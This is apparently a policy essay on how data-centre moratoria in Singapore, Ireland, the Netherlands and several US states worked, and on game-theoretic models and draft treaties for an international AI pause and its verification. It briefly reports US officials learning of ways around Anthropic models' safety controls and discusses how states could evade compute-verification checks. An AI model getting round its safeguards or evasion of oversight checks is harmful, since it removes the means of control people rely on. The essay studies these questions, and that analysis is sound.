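Since 2019, several governments that had encouraged data centres have restricted them after they outgrew the local grid, even though companies still wanted to build more. These pauses are closer to a halt on an AI buildout than the American moratoria on nuclear reactors, which came after reactors had lost most of their buyers. Several of the pauses stopped much less than their announcements suggested.

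### Singapore stops handing out land

Singapore's pause began in 2019 without a public announcement. The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped companies from building them on state land they already held. Officials needed no new law, because the state owns most of the island and companies usually have to get their sites from it. By 2020 data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity.

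Singapore's pause blocked new data centres, but projects that already had approval continued. Facebook, for example, kept building a 150-megawatt centre it had announced in 2018. The country's capacity therefore probably grew during the pause.

In January 2022 Singapore's government said it would end the pause, and that July it invited companies to bid for a small, fixed amount of capacity. Bidders had to show that cooling and other overheads would use no more than 0.3 units of electricity for each unit the computers used. A year later officials awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders, among them Microsoft and a consortium that included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The country already had some 1,400 megawatts, so the first round added less than 6 per cent. In 2024 officials promised at least 300 megawatts more, and in December 2025 they opened a second round of bidding.

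Theory predicts that a state with a strong administration and few veto players will stop quickly and restart when its leaders choose. Singapore did both, but it restarted gradually, and the government kept the power to decide how much capacity to release and to whom. It could do this because it controlled the land, so no new capacity could be built unless officials acted. The longest-lasting nuclear moratoria worked the same way.

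### Dublin and the Dutch

Data centres used 5 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14 per cent in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. Many were around Dublin, where the grid was running out of capacity. In 2021 the energy regulator considered a moratorium but instead told the grid companies to judge each application by its location, by whether the applicant could generate or store as much power as it would use, and by whether it could cut its use on request. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that new data centres in the Dublin area were unlikely to get a connection before 2028.

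Ireland announced criteria for new data centres, which in practice came close to a moratorium around Dublin. Electricity consumption still rose because companies with earlier connection contracts kept adding equipment, and data centres' share of metered electricity reached 22 per cent in 2024.

In June 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted to ban new data centres from the county, going further than the national government, which overruled them within months. A local halt lasts only if higher levels of government tolerate it, as Alameda County found with Tesla in 2020.

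In December 2025 Ireland's regulator issued lasting rules for new large data centres. Each must provide generation or storage to match its demand, on site or nearby, and over time must cover 80 per cent of its annual use with additional Irish renewable electricity. The rules make data centres more expensive to build, which the richest AI developers can most easily afford. They also encourage developers to build their own power stations, which a government trying to slow AI would want to prevent.

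In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres in July 2019 with almost no warning to the industry. They lifted the halt a year later, after writing rules on where centres could go and how much power they could draw. In 2025, Amsterdam said it would accept no new centres beyond those already planned.

In February 2022 the Dutch national government barred new "hyperscale" sites, those covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 megawatts, for nine months while it prepared permanent rules. It exempted two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses, so the ban covered only the parts of the country where the biggest builders had not yet built. The permanent rules kept the exemptions.

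In the Netherlands, local voters disrupted the industry's plans more than the national ban did. Meta wanted to build the country's largest data centre at Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people, and the council approved the plan in December 2021. Three months later a party that opposed it came first in the local elections, and in July 2022 Meta dropped the project.

### New York, Maine and Virginia

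On 14 July 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide moratorium in the United States on new large data centres. It applies to facilities of 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year. Developers who had already submitted complete permit applications can proceed.

Data centres usually take two years to go from approval to operation, so most of the sites that New York is holding back would have opened in 2028 or later. If the order expires on time, it will have delayed some openings by up to a year and persuaded some developers to go elsewhere. The governor can also end it herself, because it is an executive order.

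Maine's legislature had earlier tried to do the same by statute. In April 2026 it passed a bill to stop approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill, so the pause never took effect. She supported a pause in principle but wanted an exemption for a project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The project had strong local support and promised jobs to a town that had lost them.

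Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, much of it in Loudoun County, outside Washington. The county draws a large part of its tax revenue from them, so it has a strong financial stake in the industry. For years developers could build in much of the county without the elected supervisors' approval. In March 2025 the supervisors ended that right, and each new project now needs a public hearing and their approval. The change did not stop any project by itself, but it allows the supervisors to reject new ones.

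### Texas orders an audit

Texas has the second-largest data-centre market in the United States, after Virginia. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported 335 centres operating there and at least 248 more planned. OpenAI and Oracle are building the flagship campus of their Stargate project in Abilene.

Opposition to data centres in Texas first succeeded locally. In May 2026 Hill County's commissioners passed a pause after hours of hostile testimony, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). In a June poll, 56 per cent of Texans, and 62 per cent of rural Texans, opposed data centres in their own communities, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

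Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, posed with Google's chief executive at one of the company's Texas data centres in November 2025. By June 2026, while running for re-election, he wanted new centres to add generation to the grid and pay for their own connections, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*.

On 3 August Governor Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre waiting for a connection. No project could move forward until they had finished, and they were to refuse any that failed. ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record peak demand, with about 90 per cent of the requests coming from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's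 *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each developer would have to disclose its tax breaks, its power and water use, its owners and its efforts to limit the effects on neighbours. Most operators had ignored an earlier state survey about water, which only 28 companies answered.

The order set no completion date, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). It was also unclear whether a project could proceed once it had passed its own audit or had to wait for the statewide audit to end.

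### What the Texas order held up

Developers were never going to build most of the 474 gigawatts. They often request connections for sites they have not financed, and experts told Utility Dive (2026) that many requests were speculative or duplicates. The queue held more than 1,800 projects, but the audit covered only the 250 to 300 in "Batch Zero", the first group whose combined effect on the grid ERCOT plans to study. Those projects still totalled 200 gigawatts. According to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), ERCOT had planned most of the checks before Abbott's letter, which mainly moved them earlier and added questions.

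In practice, ERCOT stopped giving final approval to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. An ERCOT presentation (2026) lists 17 such sites that were due to connect by the end of the year and had finished every other step. At full size, which they would take about five years to reach, they would draw 6,608 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the demand in the governor's announcement.

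Smaller sites could keep connecting. In April ERCOT knew of 157 planned data centres and cryptocurrency mines of between 25 and 75 megawatts. Together they came to 8,766 megawatts, more than the 17 projects held at the last approval stage. The order also did not cover data centres already in operation, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Because it governed grid approvals, developers could also keep building sites that they could not yet switch on.

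ERCOT asked the regulator to let projects go through a required stability study before their audit was finished, so that the pause alone would not delay as many as 23 sites due to connect in the first half of 2027. On 14 August it still hoped to complete the wider Batch Zero study by its original deadline the following April. Six days later its general counsel told regulators that it would miss that deadline.

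By mid-August at least 43 companies building data centres had publicly supported the governor's approach. The largest builders may have expected to gain from it, because an audit that removes speculative projects moves serious ones up the queue. To stay in Batch Zero, developers may have to prove that they control their site, have ordered equipment with long delivery times and have posted financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. The security for a 100-megawatt site comes to $5 million, which is trivial beside the roughly $10 billion that such a site is worth over its lifetime in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. For the whole 474-gigawatt queue it would be almost $24 billion, which speculators would struggle to raise.

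### Permits and an election

A developer can partly avoid a pause on grid connections by generating its own electricity. On 21 September Abbott partly closed this gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues permits for air pollution and stormwater, to halt all permits for data centres until ERCOT had completed its review. The largest gas power plants proposed in Texas would serve data centres, and they need air permits.

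In October two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, searched public records and found 35 permitting actions since Abbott's order to pause data-centre permits. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that officials had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approvals, not processing, and that the agency had approved nothing. The agency nevertheless suspended the permits the groups had identified and shut down its automated filing system, so applicants had to send paper forms for staff to review.

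The governor had clear authority over a single agency in his own state, yet making the order work took a month and two outside groups with access to public records. A government that ordered a halt to AI training would probably have worse records.

On 3 November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, the first Democrat to win the governorship since 1990. He had led by six or seven points in summer polls (Radcliffe, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, 2026). Hinojosa had dismissed his August order, saying the pause "could be for one day" (Axios, *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals*, 2026). She wants a moratorium until the legislature meets in January and passes protections (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026).

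Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The agency then resumed its normal permit reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects but had not published its findings, which were due on 10 December, a week before the utility regulator was to discuss them. Abbott's September letter had told the agency to wait until ERCOT completed its review, but in November his office accepted the end of data collection instead. ERCOT had said that the separate pause on switching on large sites would last until the Batch Zero checks were complete.

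The permit pause may have been a campaign measure that ended with the campaign, but the dates also fit ERCOT's timetable, which since August had scheduled data collection to end in October and November. Neither Abbott's office nor Hinojosa's team immediately answered the reporter's questions. The theory of audience costs would explain an early end. Voters, most of whom disliked data centres near their homes, could punish Abbott for lifting the pause only until 3 November, although he kept his powers until January.

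Data centres were one issue among many in that election, so the result is weak evidence of whether the pause helped or hurt Abbott. But Hinojosa, the next governor, has promised a longer pause than Abbott ordered. If she reinstates it, Texas will be an example of a halt that outlasted the politician who started it because voters wanted it. If she drops the idea once she has a budget to balance, that will be a better example of time inconsistency than anything Abbott did.

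### Local ballots and a federal bill

On the same day as the Texas election, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the industry in nearly every one. According to Capital B, a news organisation that covers Black communities, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

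Most of the measures cover a single town or county, so they stop few projects directly, but they may prove hard to undo. Overturning a restriction that voters have just approved is more embarrassing for a mayor than quietly dropping a pause she ordered herself, and in some places only another ballot can repeal a voter-approved restriction.

At the federal level, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S.4214, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led a version in the House. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and shield communities from higher electricity prices and environmental damage. It would also bar exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without similar protections.

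Neither chamber has passed the bill, but its design is the strongest of any measure here. The halt would have no end date, so its opponents would normally have to win over the House, the Senate and the president to lift it. A similar condition in California, which requires a federal solution for nuclear waste, has blocked new reactors for half a century. The need to win over the House, the Senate and the president also makes the bill unlikely to pass.

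| Case | Did activity stop? | How fast? | Who was exempt? | How long did it hold? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019 | New projects only | At once | Projects with approval | About three years | Bidding for a capped amount of capacity |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, 2019 | New projects only | At once | Existing centres | One year | New local rules |
| Dublin area, 2021 | Most new grid connections | Within months | Projects with contracts | Four years or more | Lasting rules issued in December 2025 |
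| Dutch hyperscale sites, 2022 | New sites above the size limit | At once | Two northern areas | Nine months, then permanent | Nothing so far |
| New York, 2026 | New sites of 50 megawatts or more | At once | Complete permit applications | In force, for up to a year | Nothing so far |
| Maine, 2026 | No | Never took effect | Not applicable | Not applicable | The governor's veto |
| Texas grid approvals, 2026 | Switching on of large sites | The same day | Sites below 75 megawatts | Since 3 August | Tied to an audit due in December |
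| Texas environmental permits, 2026 | In part | About a month | Processing, by the governor's account | Under eight weeks | A notice from the defeated governor's office |

### Training carried on

These measures limited access to land, building permits and grid connections. They did not restrict the training of models in existing data centres, and no official asked what the chips there were being used for. A developer in Dublin or Abilene whose chips were already connected could have started the world's largest training run the day after the pause began.

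The rules still allowed new sites that may be large enough to train a frontier model. A current AI chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A data centre just below the Texas threshold of 75 megawatts could therefore hold about 37,000 chips, and training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000. New York's limit of 50 megawatts would allow about 25,000. These thresholds make sense for protecting a grid, but a government that wanted to slow AI would have to set them much lower or count chips instead of megawatts.

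A cap on electricity also loosens over time, much as a fixed cap on training compute does. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. An owner who refitted a building with the newest chips after three years, the length of Singapore's pause, could get about 2.7 times as much computing from the same power connection.

A long enough moratorium would slow training, because developers would run short of new compute and have to choose between building models and serving customers. But the effect would start about two years after the order, which is later than most of these pauses ended or are due to end. A government that wanted to slow AI this way would have to keep the moratorium in place for those two years, while its supporters lost votes and revenue and the laboratories were unaffected.

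### Does construction just move elsewhere?

The usual objection to a local pause is that construction will move elsewhere, and Singapore's case is the strongest evidence for it. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,000 megawatts, counting sites that were planned or under construction, and many of the companies building there had customers in Singapore. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of them to Johor even without the pause.

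How much construction a pause drives elsewhere depends on how far along projects are. A developer that has not chosen a site loses almost nothing by skipping New York. One that has already bought land and signed up a utility will usually wait, since starting again elsewhere could take two years and the pause lasts at most one. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a year's delay costs an American site about 5 per cent of its lifetime value, a substantial loss but rarely enough to end a project. Short pauses therefore mostly delay advanced projects and divert early ones, and the diversion is invisible because nobody records a site that a company never considered.

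The effect of a pause on total AI compute also depends on whether chips or data-centre sites are scarcer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world's chip factories make enough chips each year to fill 10 gigawatts of data centres, and that developers have 12 gigawatts of sites ready. A pause that removes 1.5 gigawatts of sites doesn't change the total, because all the chips still fit in the remaining 10.5. A second pause of the same size leaves room for only 9 gigawatts, so a tenth of the chips have no site. Early pauses may therefore look futile until one more starts to reduce the total.

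It therefore matters whether pauses spread, and some evidence suggests they do. Abbott acted 20 days after Hochul, although they belong to opposing parties. By August 2026 legislators or officials in at least 15 US states had introduced or considered moratoria or similar restrictions, according to Jones Day. Places that receive diverted projects can also restrict them. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet applications and rejected nearly 30 per cent of them within months. In late 2025 it stopped approving the types of centre that use the most water.

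The lockdowns of March 2020 also spread quickly between neighbours, and there too it is unclear whether governments copied one another or responded to the same conditions. Texas and New York may have acted independently. Both had rising demand on the grid, angry residents and an election in November, which would be enough to produce two similar orders in one summer. Most of the 15 states had only introduced or considered a restriction. Of the three statewide measures that reached a governor, in New York, Maine and Texas, one was vetoed and one partly ended within eight weeks.

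Relocation is better documented so far than the spread of moratoria, because data centres have been built in Johor while most of the copied moratoria are not in force. The spread of moratoria may still matter more in the long run. The United States has more AI data centres than any other country, and if Virginia, Texas and a few other large markets all restricted new sites for several years, developers would struggle to replace those sites quickly elsewhere in the country.

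Companies could still build abroad. The Gulf states would welcome more data centres, and chips that can't be installed in Texas can go to Abu Dhabi if export rules allow it. S.4214 addresses this by restricting hardware exports, which no governor or county has the power to do. Only an agreement with other countries could limit the chips they make and install themselves.

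## Models and draft agreements for an AI pause

No two states have agreed to pause AI development. At their September 2026 summit, American and Chinese leaders agreed only to a channel for discussing the risks. The evidence on whether a joint pause could last therefore comes from models and draft agreements. Most of this work treats each country as a single player that can stop its own laboratories once its leaders decide to. Italy in 2020 and Texas in 2026 give reason to doubt that assumption.

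### The shrinking time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower gains ground through its own research and by picking up methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops and the follower does not, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets close. In the simplest case, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed $a$, the gap starts at $G_0$ and diffusion works at rate $\delta$, the follower catches up after

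$$T^*=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. In Gan's fuller example, diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

If both countries stop improving their models but keep working on safety, the gap between them stays the same. But both go on installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and restart its own programme within that time.

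Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter such a programme. Each values a mutual pause at 2.5 and a mutual race at 1. A country that pulls ahead in secret while the other waits gets 3.2, and the country that waits gets 0.6. These values assume that survival is worth 1, control over the outcome is worth 4 (which the two countries normally split), pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause. A mutual pause is therefore worth $0.9\times(1+2)-0.2=2.5$.

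If the leader detects a breach in time, it restarts, and the cheat gets only 1, the value of a race. With a chance $p$ of detection, the expected value of cheating is $3.2-2.2p$, which falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when $p$ is about 32 per cent. A one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But inspectors must detect the breach before the follower catches up, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed.

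In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring costs above that amount. At the cost Gan assumes, enough monitoring stays within this limit only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. After 18.9 months of the pause, it would need less time than that.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep pausing |
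|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The game applies only to the first 31.8 months of the example's planned 36-month pause, because a follower that started cheating any later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

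These dates all depend on assumed inputs, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Some of the assumptions also favour the pause. At a 32 per cent chance of detection, a secret programme would succeed about two times in three, a risk few defence ministries would accept. The model also holds each government's estimate of the danger fixed. By its formulas, if either government came to believe that a race carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of the 40 per cent Gan assumes, the pause would be unsustainable from the first day. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a government that regretted signing to stay in the pause.

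Greater fear of AI can also weaken deterrence. In a variant of the model where a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing, and the response time shrinks only for that reason. If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay constant. A moratorium on new data centres does little to slow training that is allowed to continue, but it could make a pause in training last much longer. Both governments would have to enforce the two measures together on all their laboratories, including military ones.

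### A treaty with no end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with a commentary on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that building superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) with present methods would kill everyone.

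The draft treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It bans new runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly less than some developers near the frontier were using in 2025. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. Companies can keep serving customers with existing models but cannot retrain them with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

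Within 120 days, each country must also move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared buildings that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach the limit for new models but only about ten weeks to reach the limit for retraining existing ones, so the retraining limit would be much easier to evade.

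The United States and China are initially the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. This should help the treaty last, because either country can stop the limits from being loosened, but it also lets either country stop them from being tightened. They would need tightening because a fixed cap on compute becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, largely to prevent this. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

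A government that regretted signing could therefore weaken the treaty without leaving it. To leave openly, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. That is a far heavier penalty than any in the treaties the draft copies, but the other members would have to enforce it. They could impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb data centres, and the treaty would forbid retaliation. Those threats might deter a small state, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing the other's data centres. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips.

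Domestically, the treaty would require more than any government in the historical cases managed. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To move chips, they suggest that the government use its constitutional power to take private property in return for compensation. Compensation might be modest if owners kept their chips and continued to earn from them. Meeting the 120-day deadline is more doubtful, since Texas needed a month and two watchdog groups to make a single agency stop processing permits. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose working toward it in stages.

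### Checking that nobody is training

A treaty like this depends on finding chips and learning how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews methods for doing both, assuming that violators would have a state's resources.

Inspectors could find chips with existing technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its responses to servers in known places, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake those responses.

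An owner could show what its chips are doing by recording every job they run. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and the owner would have to show that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. This would require almost complete records. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes a single H100 about 280,000 hours at full theoretical speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so its owner would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them.

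Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. The chips could still answer customers' questions, which requires moving little data, but could not efficiently train a model together with thousands of others. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require anyone to reveal code. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work for many kinds of rules.

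Most of the technical methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them. A government must therefore be able to let foreign inspectors into private companies and keep them there, and they assume substantial political will for this. The methods would also work against a government that signed sincerely and later changed its mind, because cameras and registers it had already accepted would reveal a restart. The government could still expel the inspectors, but that would warn the other parties.

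### How a pause should end

Finke (2026) examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly govern how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause to quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, and North Korea invoked one to quit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

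Finke recommends a five-year agreement to cap training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

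Finke would let governments that regret joining leave fairly easily. A member that wanted to resume training could refuse to agree on conditions or an extension and wait for the five-year cap to lapse, whereas the treaty by Scher and colleagues would continue until both great powers agreed to change it. Finke accepts this because signatories who see no way out may never sign, or may cheat. Little except reputation would hold the great powers to the deal anyway. Finke acknowledges a drawback of the fixed date, which is that developers who expect the cap to lapse would spend the five years preparing and would know when to lobby.

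The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A also has a fixed end date. In Gan's summary, Washington and Beijing promise in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, training runs take place only in data centres that inspectors have audited, and research is open.

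A five-year pause is much longer than the 36 months in Gan's example, and it would start from stronger models, which make research faster. Plan A would therefore need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute. The two countries would have six years between the agreement and the pause to develop both. No American president could serve continuously from 2029 to 2040, so at least one would have to keep a predecessor's promise. In the United States, the plan would need laws that apply to every developer and that a new president could not cancel by executive order.

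### Making a promise of restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, in which the United States keeps developing powerful AI but commits never to use it to threaten another country's survival. The promise is meant to reassure rivals who might otherwise attack first. It has the same time inconsistency problem as a pause, but in an extreme form, because by the time the United States could break it, there may be nobody strong enough to object.

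The penalty for breaking a pause agreement may look large today but become trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer and stronger. Even a sincere promise may not last, because the people in office change, as do the aims of those who stay, and a government may come to regret signing.

Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack and so would spend the money too. A public promise works only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the value of dominance, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

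Patell and Guest see more potential in deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A very powerful United States might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. Such a deposit would probably work better for a pause, because a government that wanted to resume training would need the chips it stood to lose. But owners replace chips every few years, so the government would have to keep renewing the deposit.

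Domestically, Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger say over first strikes and tightening the rules for reporting covert operations. The wording would matter a great deal, because one earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might involve no troops and end sooner. Congress would also not restrain a president who changed course if it agreed with the change.

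Another idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if one participant reported serious non-performance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Russian and Chinese objections. But the deal had no comparable penalty for the United States, which left in 2018 under a new president. An AI agreement would need a penalty that worked against its most powerful members.

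### Will a pause collapse?

The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational government would keep to a pause. Countries normally cooperate because a country that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, they could not punish it for cheating. The essay adds that rivals cannot check compliance, because a forbidden research programme can look like safety work until it succeeds. It argues that a government that cannot estimate the odds should therefore choose the option whose worst result it would regret least. The essay concludes that this option is racing, because a country caught cheating faces sanctions, while a country that keeps to the pause could lose everything if a rival cheats.

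Cooperation can survive a constant yearly risk of the game ending, because that risk has the same effect as ordinary impatience. The mathematical part of this argument is therefore too strong in requiring some chance that the game never ends. Gan's model also includes a decisive breakout, yet a pause holds for a time because the other country can respond before the breakout succeeds. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether rivals can check compliance, which seems much harder for research than for chips.

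A reader's reply to the essay makes a different objection, that the AI itself might win the race. A country that cheats could then lose along with everyone else, and a pause gives people time to improve the odds. The essay's writer answers that a pause would leave the race to the least cautious. Gan's example gives a country that races alone a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under Gan's formulas, if that chance were 34 per cent, cheating would be worth no more than pausing, and the pause would need no monitoring. But a government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so its beliefs matter more than the structure of the game, and those beliefs can change after an election or a leadership struggle.

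### Will it become permanent?

Other critics fear that a temporary pause would never end. They often cite Germany, where a three-month moratorium in 2011 led to the closure of every nuclear reactor. They argue that nobody can prove a new AI model is safe, so no official will want to sign the order to resume. Chips would pile up during the pause, so a restart could bring a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would give officials another reason to wait. As training became cheaper, a ban would need ever more intrusive surveillance to work.

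Germany's moratorium became permanent because it returned the country to a phase-out it had already adopted, and because a large majority in parliament wanted one. Public opinion could also make an AI pause permanent in the United States, where voters have recently rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them. But the value of resuming AI development would grow each year, whereas idle reactors deteriorate.

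Other moratoria suggest that a pause is more likely to end if someone is writing the rules for resuming. Biologists suspended some kinds of gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them within about two years under new safety guidelines. The American government stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and started again in 2017, once it had a review process. The nuclear powers' moratorium on weapons tests began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, but a 1963 treaty permanently banned tests everywhere except underground.

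The pause in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the most likely to become permanent, because it has no end date and both great powers must agree to relax it. The pause in Finke's proposal, which includes a body to write the conditions for resuming, is more likely to end too early.

Making a pause hard to reverse can also make it more likely to collapse. In Gan's model, the follower complies because the leader would restart quickly after a breach. Each month the leader needs to restart ends cooperation about four months sooner. In the example, cooperation would last only about four months if the leader had to give Finke's four months' notice before restarting, and it would never begin with the year's notice in the draft treaty. An agreement that relied on the threat to restart would therefore have to let a country resume at once when a rival broke the rules. The draft treaty relies on sanctions,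 sabotage and force instead. A pause written into a country's constitution or tied to a referendum would convince its own investors, but a rival might reasonably conclude that it could cheat for months before the country could respond.

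## The United States and China: means of stopping and reasons not to

In June 2026 the United States made a developer withdraw two finished models, which is the best evidence so far of what an American halt might look like. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly ordered any company to stop training a model.

### One letter and two models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no practical way to limit access to Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

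Officials had heard of ways to get around the models' safety controls. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other developers' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The export control order did not go through other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the law didn't require it to, according to S&P Global (2026).

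About two weeks later the department let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By then OpenAI was being careful too. On 26 June it released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it got approval for a broad launch around 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps add up to licensing without a law behind it. (The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the administration.)

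President Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony, saying that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Lawfare. The order he did sign, on 2 June, said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence.

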